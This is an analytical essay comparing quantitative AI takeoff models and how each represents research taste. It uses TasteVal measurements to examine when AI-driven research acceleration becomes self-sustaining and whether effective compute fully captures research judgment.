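When the model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect much new evidence about takeoff speed within a year. TasteVal appeared ten months later and estimated the slope, the model's most important input.

Jaffe and Sherburn express the slope in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Model treats as measuring the logarithm of effective compute. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, AI taste doubles about every 8 points. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. If the index rises 15 points per year, as in the August update, taste would double every 3.7 months at the TasteVal rate, instead of every 6.4 months under Kokotajlo's settings.

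Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with the new figure:

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, and state three assumptions:

- Continuation: taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the model runs.
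- Unmeasured components: the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Parameters: everything else follows Kokotajlo's August settings.

They also assume that taste improves as quickly with general capability in a company's own research as it does on TasteVal's tasks.

The formula for b shows roughly why the chance of a singularity rises so much. About half of Kokotajlo's simulations cross the threshold, so suppose that a typical one has b = 1 and m equal to β. If taste doubles every 4.6 points instead of every 8, m is 8 / 4.6 = 1.74 times as large, and

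b = 2^(1/1.74 − 1) ≈ 0.75

After a first doubling of six months, the next three would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months instead of six months each. This is a simplification, because every simulation has its own m and β and includes growing compute, and because a steeper slope also shortens the first doubling.

The same calculation shows how much depends on the measurement:

| ECI points per doubling of taste | Source of the figure | b |
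|---|---|---|
| 15.7 | TasteVal's trend before December 2025 | 1.95 |
| 8.8 | Slow end of the interval for the recent trend | 1.07 |
| 8 | Kokotajlo's August settings | 1 |
| 4.6 | TasteVal's trend since December 2025 | 0.75 |
| 3.1 | Fast end of the interval for the recent trend | 0.65 |

The interval for the recent trend includes Kokotajlo's figure and values on both sides of the threshold. TasteVal's results therefore make a singularity more likely in the model but don't rule out the slower case. The conclusion depends even more on the assumption that the recent trend will continue. A forecaster who thinks the past year was a temporary burst, and that taste will return to its earlier trend, would get a b of almost 2.

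The assumption about unmeasured components also favors a faster takeoff. Suppose choosing problems matters as much as designing and interpreting experiments, but AI improves at it only half as fast. If overall taste is the geometric mean of the two, it doubles every 6.1 points and b is about 0.85.

### Is a compute multiplier the same as T?

The substitution also treats two different quantities as one. TasteVal's multiplier applies to experiment compute, while T in the AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput. Jaffe and Sherburn write that doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling physical experiment compute. In the AI Futures Model, the two effects differ because extra compute has diminishing returns.

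With the median exponent of 0.65, doubling the number of chips multiplies throughput by at most 2^0.65 = 1.57, which requires unlimited coding labor. With coding labor at today's level, throughput rises by a factor of about 1.34, while doubling T always doubles research effort.

If TasteVal's multiplier worked like extra chips, one doubling of it would equal at most 0.65 doublings of T. Taste in the model's sense would then double every 4.6 / 0.65 = 7.1 points, close to Kokotajlo's 8. In the simplified example, b would fall from 1 to 0.92 instead of 0.75, so most of the substitution's effect would disappear.

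But on TasteVal, a researcher with a multiplier of 2 makes the same progress as a baseline researcher in half the time, without extra chips. In the model's terms, the two have the same throughput per hour, but the first has twice the research effort per hour, so T is twice as high. On this reading, Jaffe and Sherburn were right to use 4.6 without converting it, but their comparison with physical compute is misleading.

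Chip time is also close to calendar time for the models on TasteVal. Their median run lasted 48 hours with a budget of 40 chip hours. At a company where researchers spend more time waiting for approvals, data or each other, halving the chip time would save a smaller share of the calendar time.

It is harder to tell whether a result from one chip applies to a company with thousands, which can run many experiments at once. If better taste mainly helps a researcher use the last result to design the next experiment, part of the advantage could disappear when hundreds of experiments start at once. But good taste may be especially valuable when a company has to choose hundreds of experiments that do not repeat each other.

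Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel compute would probably grow faster than the one they measured. The AI Futures Model's formula implies the same, since matching a doubling of T takes 2^(1/0.65) = 2.9 times as many chips. But a forecaster would have to convert such a multiplier back into T before using it, which would cancel the faster growth.

The TasteVal paper does not convert the multiplier into T. An experiment could help settle this by giving researchers the same deadline but different numbers of chips, then measuring how many extra chips a weaker researcher needs to match a stronger one. The model may also need work. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to think more about limits on how fast research steps can follow one another, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the bottleneck.

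### What moved the forecasts in 2026?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026, but mostly for reasons other than taste. In its April update, the project moved its forecast for the Automated Coder earlier because of progress in coding agents and METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete.

In August, the forecasters estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by separately extrapolating METR's measurements, the leading AI company's revenue, and the speedup that AI gives programmers. They trusted the last method most. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. None of the three methods includes taste, and they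 all gave similar dates.

Lifland's steeper slope for taste made the forecast takeoff faster, while the new delay for training runs slowed it. Halstead also reasoned from the early TasteVal results that if AI was closer to human-level taste than the forecasters had thought, it was probably closer to human-level coding too.

The large change came on November 10, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

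They named METR's report on Anthropic's twofold speedup as the single biggest reason. METR also considered speedups from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and its figure for AI's share of the increase, roughly 80%, was a guess. Taste appeared in one of several forecasts that Lifland and colleagues compared:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
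| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each ECI point adds to AI's effect on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Even in the forecast based on taste, the straight-line projection reached the level of the top human researcher earlier mainly because general AI capability had been improving faster than its historical trend.

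METR's estimate of AI's contribution therefore matters for claims about taste. If something other than AI caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, the forecasters kept simulations that overstate AI's capabilities and probably its taste.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but did not rule out experiment compute in the same way. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

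Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made individual researchers as productive as some calculations assume. Tadepalli's own earlier calculation explained most of the acceleration by assuming that AI makes researchers 7 times as fast, a figure based loosely on informal polls of Anthropic's staff. In the same model, a company with that speedup would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies a labor speedup of about 1.3 times and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

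The comparison probably understates AI's effect, because the baseline was GPT-5.2, already a capable model, rather than working without AI. It also concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little larger than 1.12. If it were 1.2, the simulations that match it would typically have AI with worse taste, and the model would forecast a later date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

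Other readers of the November update agreed with its direction but not its confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

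Tadepalli's other objection is that even after AI has automated research, a company might need data from medicine, law or engineering before its AI could outperform experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take a long time. METR studied the automation of AI research at Anthropic, so its report provides no evidence about this later step. A taste-only singularity would make AI research faster, but it wouldn't necessarily make data from other fields easier to collect.

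## How do other takeoff models represent the quality of research?

Most takeoff models have no variable for research taste, but their designers still have to decide what a company gains when its AI gets better at research. Some models use the share of research tasks that AI can do, and others convert better AI into a larger number of AI researchers. A few leave researchers out or estimate only the total effect on research. These choices determine how much difference better judgment can make in each model.

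### Choosing experiments as a task to automate

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also known as the Full Takeoff Model, treats AI research as a collection of tasks. AI takes over a task once AI has enough effective compute. Human and AI labor then combine with research compute to improve software. In the model, AI can therefore speed up research long before it can do every research task.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to the whole economy in a model called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Investment pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable and lets it gradually automate human work. Automation raises output, some of which funds further investment. In GATE, AI improves only through more physical compute and better algorithms. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying the general dynamics of automation and does not treat its results as forecasts.

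Both models can represent choosing experiments only as another task for AI to automate, probably one of the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe how human researchers meanwhile move to the tasks AI hasn't automated. If AI automates 95% of research tasks, the other 5% get 20 times as much human effort as before.

Suppose the remaining 5% consists of choosing experiments. A company would have 20 times as many people deciding what to run, but many of them would suggest the same experiments. Once AI takes over this task too, a model of this kind can represent better choices only as more work spent choosing. That is reasonable for tasks such as labeling data, where twice as much work is worth about twice as much, but less reasonable for judgment.

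### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model for METR also counts automated tasks. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (E / E_half)^v

L is the company's human labor, C is its compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from labor and compute. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that.

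Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never hold up research. All the human researchers can therefore work on the remaining tasks. If AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and if AI does 99%, each gets 100 times as much.

In the second equation, raising f from 50% to 99% of tasks multiplies f / (1 − f) by 99, which takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required increase is between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold.

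The model starts in January 2026, when he assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and half of AI research and that software efficiency was growing fivefold per year. Human labor doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. By 2035, software efficiency has risen between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold in most simulations.

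Much of this growth comes from more chips. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ about 0.7. With those values, automating 99% of the labor multiplies research output by 100^0.2 = 2.5, while 10 times the compute multiplies it by 5. In the AI Futures Model, replacing a typical staff with AI that has the taste of the top human researcher multiplies research effort by 3.70 / 1.09 = 3.4. If that figure is right, a takeoff model that leaves out taste misses a larger gain than the one from automating 99% of the labor.

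Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and deliberately conservative. He also objected that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls how the length of coding tasks grows, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Early research taste contributes to f, since Kwa counts it as part of coding. The equations don't represent superhuman taste, because the most AI can do in them is complete a task without delay. Kwa therefore limits the model to timelines.

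The equations also rule out a taste-only singularity. When f is close to 1, L / (1 − f) grows as E^v, so research effort grows as E^(αv) if human labor and compute stay fixed. The product αv therefore has the same role as m in the AI Futures Model, and progress accelerates only if αv exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.35 × (1 / 1.5) ≈ 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so progress slows in every simulation unless the company adds people or chips.

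Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But a company that has automated 99% of its research may still depend on people for the last 1%. If that 1% includes choosing research problems, the company could reach 99% automation well before it has a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Converting better AI into more AI

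Eth and Davidson studied what happens after AI has automated all AI research, if a company's hardware stays the same. They begin with a simplified case in which AI researchers write papers but never get better at it. After enough papers, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, so progress speeds up.

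Eth and Davidson represent the returns to software research with a single parameter, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

Real AI also becomes more capable, so the paper counts a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI systems would. The paper calls this a choice of units. It means that r includes better judgment but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judgment.

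The condition turns out to be the one for a taste-only singularity. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long. If taste is the only thing that improves, a doubling of software in Eth and Davidson's sense is simply a doubling of taste, and

r = m / β

The AI Futures Project's median settings from December 2025 correspond to an r of 0.79. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4.

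Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers. They got 1.4 for image recognition (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. These figures leave out gains in capability, which they thought could plausibly double r. They also allowed for up to another doubling from techniques that improve an AI after its main training.

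Without these adjustments, the chess figure is below the threshold and the image recognition interval extends both above and below it. The case for acceleration therefore depends partly on a guess about how much AI adds to research as it becomes more capable, similar to the guess the AI Futures Project makes about taste.

### What a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth

Davidson and Houlden's later model explicitly converts an improvement in researcher quality into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. In Davidson's example, a researcher who is one standard deviation more productive is worth three ordinary researchers, and tripling the staff makes research 1.5 times as fast. The model applies the same conversion for each standard deviation, so an improvement of six standard deviations makes research 1.5^6 ≈ 11 times as fast, which the model represents as 3^6 = 729 times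 as many workers.

Davidson does not believe that 729 average researchers could necessarily do what one genius does, or that adding copies would help forever. But if most of the workers in the equations represent better judgment, it is more reasonable to assume that adding more of them always helps. Davidson hopes that the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel.

Davidson's median settings imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast by improving AI. Davidson checked this by combining the ratio of 6.25 between top and median researchers, from the survey behind AI 2027, with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates weaker from stronger experts. This gave a speedup of only 2.2 times for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

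The difference compounds, so after three tenfold gains, research would be 64 times as fast at the higher rate and 11 times as fast at the lower one. The lower rate is fairly close to the AI Futures Model's, in which taste alone rises by a factor of 1.8 per tenfold gain. The two rates are close partly because both rely on what insiders believe about the gap between median and top researchers.

The figure of 2.2 could be too low. Greenblatt seems to have assumed that developers would use some of their gains to run more and faster copies, so the full gain in quality would be larger. Davidson also thought that returns might increase above the human range, because an AI smarter than everyone before it could find ideas that had been out of reach. Comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, instead of with the median, might show whether returns already increase among human researchers.

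Counting researchers' intelligence as labor matters most when compute is scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula similar to the one for experiment throughput in the AI Futures Model, with ρ at −0.2. Under this formula, if compute stays fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Their intelligence can't raise this limit because it enters the formula as labor.

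The AI Futures Model also limits how much coding labor can speed up research, to about 15 times, but it multiplies that speedup by the improvement in research taste. With unlimited coders and 10 times today's taste, research would be about 150 times as fast. Two modelers could agree on how good AI will become and how scarce chips will be, yet disagree by a large factor about the speed of research if only one of them multiplies the output of experiments by taste.

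### Can more researchers replace better ones?

Economists' models of research usually assume that a company can always speed up its research by adding researchers, even if each addition helps less. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this stops being true at some point. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth no more than one. No number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds.

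Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can happen at once:

effective research input = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology

Parallelization technology includes everything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. After AI automates research, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than a company's ability to organize them. The usual forecasts still hold if this ability keeps pace. If it grows more slowly, an intelligence explosion takes longer, or research speeds up once without continuing to accelerate.

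Converting research quality into an equivalent number of researchers would give wrong results if a company could usefully coordinate only a limited number of them. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 1,000. Now suppose the AI's judgment improves by an amount that a modeler treats as equivalent to tripling the staff. The equation would show no gain from going from 10,000 researchers to 30,000, even though the 1,000 useful researchers would be choosing better experiments.

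Trammell avoids this mistake by keeping better taste separate from extra researchers. Better taste could also reduce the number of rounds needed, which is roughly what TasteVal's compute multiplier measures.

No one knows how soon the limit would matter. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in Kanke's experiments had this weakness, often starting with the same idea.

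Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a set time. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would show how many weaker agents can match one stronger agent, if any number can. Until somebody runs such a test, the exchange rate in the Forethought models remains a guess, especially far above the human range.

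### Experiment compute as the only input

Researchers do not appear at all in the main model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Software efficiency depends only on experiment compute:

dS/dt = constant × S^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

The exponent λ allows for diminishing returns to running more experiments at once. Whitfill and colleagues chose this form because compute could plausibly be the main bottleneck, and because it makes the link between compute and capability simple. They measure capability by the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of that length also grows half as fast.

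They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues point out that the model can't produce an intelligence explosion from software alone, since neither human nor AI labor affects progress. In an appendix, they add human labor to the equation. Halving the growth of compute then slows capability growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the forecast is not very sensitive to the number of human researchers. The appendix doesn't test what happens when AI makes research better.

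A model could easily include better research taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. If a company's chips and its AI's taste both doubled in a year, the company would learn as much as it would from quadrupling its chips alone. Slower growth in chips would then matter less, and progress could accelerate if taste improved fast enough. The forecast of long delays therefore depends on AI not getting much better at choosing experiments.

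### How much must each gain in capability speed up research?

A modeler can also estimate AI's total effect on research without modeling how AI helps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* because they think how research benefits from more intelligence is poorly understood. In their model, research effort combines human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute (the computing power that runs AI researchers).

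They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up without any more people or chips. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- Return to research: the percentage growth in software efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. They estimate 1, since both seem to have been tripling every year.
- Effect of AI on research: the growth in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
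- Effect of software on capability: the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. They estimate 6.5.

The effect of AI on research therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5 = 0.154, or roughly 15% more research effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

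For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The gain per point is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

This is about 9%, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains and labor is only one input to research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and each recent point has probably added more than earlier ones did.

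The comparison depends heavily on the return to research. Epoch AI now estimates that software efficiency grows 10-fold per year rather than 3-fold. If research effort still triples every year, the return rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 0.073, slightly below the estimate of 0.087. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

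Cunningham and colleagues include any effect of taste in the total but leave modeling it to future work. In their breakdown of the total, more capable AI helps only by getting more work out of each unit of inference compute. Each ECI point multiplies this output by e^γ, where γ is the return to researcher quality. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute.

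### Adding TasteVal's results

Jaffe and Sherburn added better experiments to this calculation. Since December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, which is the same as growing by ln(2) / 4.6 = 0.151 per point. Better taste makes experiment compute more productive, so its effect depends on how much of the research budget goes to experiments. Better AI researchers have an effect of γ on the part of the budget that pays for inference. The condition becomes

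0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers > 0.154

Jaffe and Sherburn assume that AI directs all the experiments and that no research money goes to people, so the two shares add up to 1. The table shows the γ required for different budgets:

| Share spent on experiments | γ required without taste | γ required with taste |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
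| 75% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 3.08 | 0.21 |

Without taste, a company that spends half its budget on experiments would need a γ above the whole estimated range for progress to be self-sustaining. Almost any value in the range is enough once taste is included. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore conclude that progress is self-sustaining for almost any budget if γ exceeds about 0.21.

The conclusion depends on full automation because, in this calculation, money spent on people becomes no more productive as AI improves. If people still receive a third of the budget, γ has to exceed 0.23 even when the company spends almost nothing on experiments. Once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, no value of γ in the estimated range is high enough. Companies today employ many researchers and spend heavily on experiments, so the result describes a possible future company, not current ones.

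The calculation also depends on TasteVal's trend, which is uncertain. At the slow end of the trend's interval, taste doubles every 8.8 points and contributes 0.079 per point instead of 0.151. A fully automated company that spends half its budget on experiments would then need a γ of 0.23. The calculation may also count taste twice. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ excludes experimental taste, but an AI that reasons better may get more out of each unit of inference compute by choosing better experiments.

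In this calculation, the multiplier works like extra chips. If taste works only this way, a company that spent everything on experiments would reach 0.151, just short of the 0.154 threshold. If the multiplier instead worked like T in the AI Futures Model, taste would contribute the full 0.151 regardless of the budget, and even a small gain from better AI researchers would then be enough to pass the threshold.

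### Comparison of the models

| Model | Inputs to research | Where better judgment enters | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Coding labor, experiment compute | Taste multiplies experiment throughput | Better choices get more out of scarce chips |
| Full Takeoff Model | Human and AI labor, compute | Share of tasks automated | AI can help before it can do everything |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Compute and better algorithms, funded by investment | Share of tasks automated | Shows how automation affects the economy |
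| METR | Human labor, compute | Share of tasks automated, with no gain above human level | Simple and conservative |
| Eth and Davidson | AI researchers on fixed hardware | Counts as running more AI | Puts efficiency and capability in one unit |
| Trammell | Research inputs, up to a limit on parallel work | Separate from the number of researchers | Extra researchers eventually duplicate work |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Experiment compute | Nowhere | Compute may be the main bottleneck |
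| Cunningham and colleagues | People, experiment compute, inference compute | Total effect of each ECI point | Avoids assumptions about how AI helps |
| Jaffe and Sherburn's extension | Experiment compute, inference compute | Taste multiplies experiment compute | TasteVal provides a measured rate |

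## Does a separate taste variable concede that effective compute is incomplete?

People arguing about takeoff often describe self-improvement as growth in one quantity, usually effective compute, that speeds up its own further growth. The AI Futures Project adds research taste as a separate variable, which might seem like an admission that effective compute leaves out something important.

Whether it does depends on what "separate variable" means. The phrase can stand for three different claims:

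- Own role: taste affects research in a way that no other input does.
- Uncertain link: forecasters don't know how much taste an AI has at a given level of effective compute.
- Independent movement: taste can rise or fall while effective compute stays the same.

A separate taste variable would contradict the idea that one number can describe an AI's progress only if taste could change independently of effective compute. In the AI Futures Model, taste has its own role and an uncertain link to effective compute, but taste cannot change independently.

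### Testing the claims against the model

Taste has a different role from coding because it multiplies everything a company gets from its experiments, while a shortage of chips limits the gains from coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum post about the December version, describes taste as the only skill besides coding that the modelers track. But effective compute determines both skills, so tracking taste separately does not by itself concede that effective compute is incomplete.

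The link between effective compute and taste is uncertain, and the modelers' simulations differ on its strength. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, an AI with 100 times the effective compute of the first Automated Coder has about 3.1 times its taste. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, which imply that taste rises more steeply with effective compute, the same AI has about 5.6 times the Automated Coder's taste.

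The modelers use two correlated settings for coding and taste to allow for the possibility that AI becomes an excellent coder quickly but a good judge of experiments slowly. If they were sure that the two always improved together, they could use a single setting for both.

Within one simulation, though, the slope never changes, so taste cannot move independently of effective compute. A computer could resume a paused simulation from just the date and the current software efficiency. The date determines the company's chips and human staff, because the modelers set those in advance. Multiplying training compute by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines the AI's taste. Taste is not a state variable, because the computer can recalculate it from these other values.

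Because the forecasters added a delay for training runs in August, the computer also has to save the progress of the current training run and the effective compute of the AI already in use, but it still doesn't need to save that AI's taste.

Human researchers don't change the result, because the model keeps their distribution of taste fixed and doesn't include events such as a company's best scientist resigning. The company in the model can also raise its AI's research taste only by raising effective compute, which improves the AI's coding too.

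### Why the uncertain link could still be a concession

A critic could reply that admitting the link between effective compute and research taste is uncertain already concedes a lot. Effective compute is defined as the training compute that today's methods would need to match a given model. A forecaster can't work out from that definition how much better an AI gets at choosing experiments when effective compute doubles, so the AI Futures Project had to estimate it from other evidence.

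The definition also requires a test of whether two models match. Two models can match on a test that covers only coding and still differ in research taste. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the modelers wrote that they would like to interpret effective compute as "abstract 'capability' or ECI or something". This interpretation avoids choosing a narrow test, but it assumes that one scale can represent every skill that matters for research.

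The project's own earlier forecast shows why this assumption could fail. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what developers would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher, and how long it would take people without AI help:

| What developers would need | Probability | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing, because the coder already has the skills | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more compute than those for coding | 25% | 2 years |
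| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years |
| New science | 30% | About 5 years |

A training environment is a set of tasks on which an AI practices and receives scores. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested environments in which an AI leads a team of AI coders in replicating a paper, or predicts an experiment's result before the experiment runs. An AI whose training data ended six months ago could also try to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then.

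Suppose a company adds these exercises and they improve only research judgment. Effective compute measured by a coding test would stay the same while taste improved. It would rise if the test also covered research, because the exercises would then count as an improvement in software efficiency.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the broader sense of effective compute when they described the case of compute-intensive training. They expected the superhuman researcher to arrive after some increase in effective compute, and they counted more sophisticated training environments among the improvements that would produce that increase.

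Counting every improvement this way keeps effective compute complete, but it makes the slope less reliable. One company could double its effective compute mostly by improving its AI's coding, and another mostly by improving its AI's taste. A forecaster who knew only that both had doubled couldn't tell which AI was the better researcher.

The case that requires new science is even harder to represent with a fixed slope. Taste might barely improve for several years, then jump when somebody invents a training method that needs much less data. The AI Futures Model can average over this possibility by using shallower slopes in some simulations, but taste still rises smoothly with effective compute in each simulation.

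### Why it might not be a concession

Takeoff models without a taste variable also need an uncertain conversion. METR's simpler model has to convert effective compute into the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa lists that conversion as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines, along with how to measure algorithmic progress. If needing an uncertain conversion shows that effective compute is incomplete, METR's model has the same problem.

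The AI Futures Model treats taste as determined by effective compute, although the exact relationship is uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't by itself make effective compute incomplete. Similarly, temperature determines the pressure of a gas in a sealed tank, even if an engineer has to take measurements to learn the exact relationship. Temperature would be an incomplete predictor of pressure if gas could leak, because two tanks at the same temperature could then have different pressures.

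The way taste is measured might also seem to make it part of effective compute. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the compute multiplier over a statistical scale of latent ability, partly because the multiplier gives scores in units of effective compute, which forecasters can use directly.

"Effective compute" means different things in different models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of self-improvement, the term covers the computing power that runs AI researchers.

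| Source | Type of compute | What makes it more effective |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Training compute | Better algorithms and data |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiment compute | Better experimental taste |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Compute that runs AI researchers | More research from each unit of compute |

A company with better taste makes more progress with the same experiment compute, but the effective compute of a model it has already trained doesn't change. Expressing taste in units of compute makes it easier to use in a forecast, but doesn't show that an AI's effective training compute determines its taste.

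### What TasteVal shows about the link

The close match between taste and general capability is stronger evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single straight line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, and two lines, one before GPT-5.2 and one after, accounted for 95%. If taste had little to do with general capability, the points should be much more scattered.

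However, release dates predict taste equally well. Two lines fitted to release date account for 96% of the variation in taste, and a single line accounts for 82%. General capability, training budgets, the number of research exercises in training and companies' efforts to automate research all grew over the same period, so the data can't show which of them improved taste.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* described a similar difficulty in a 2013 study in which Nagy and colleagues compared how 62 technologies improved. A rule based on elapsed time worked almost as well as one based on cumulative production, because production usually grows exponentially with time.

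The faster growth of taste after December 2025 has at least two possible explanations. One is that taste always rises slowly at low levels of general capability and quickly at higher ones. Effective compute would then still determine taste, but the relationship would be a curve instead of the model's fixed slope. Another is that companies changed how they train AI in a way that improved research judgment more than other skills. In that case, taste grew partly independently of effective compute.

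Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing new models that are no more capable overall than the leading models of 2025. The new models should have better taste than the old ones if training changed, but the same taste if capability alone determines it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three recent models that were behind the frontier when they came out, but left them out of the fitted trends. Three models would also be too few to settle the question.

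The effect of longer thinking is harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Model. Opus 5.0's multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum reasoning effort. The intervals overlap, but Opus 5.0 probably has better taste when it can think for longer. Reasoning effort doesn't change its training compute or software efficiency, so its effective compute stays the same. In the AI Futures Model with the December median settings, a gain in taste that large would require about 25 times as much effective compute.

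The modelers could answer that they estimate an AI's taste for a fixed thinking budget, much as their definition of an Automated Coder allows the AI 5% of the company's compute. This works as long as companies keep the budget roughly constant. A company that moved many chips from running experiments to thinking about them could improve its AI's taste in a way the model's formula doesn't include.

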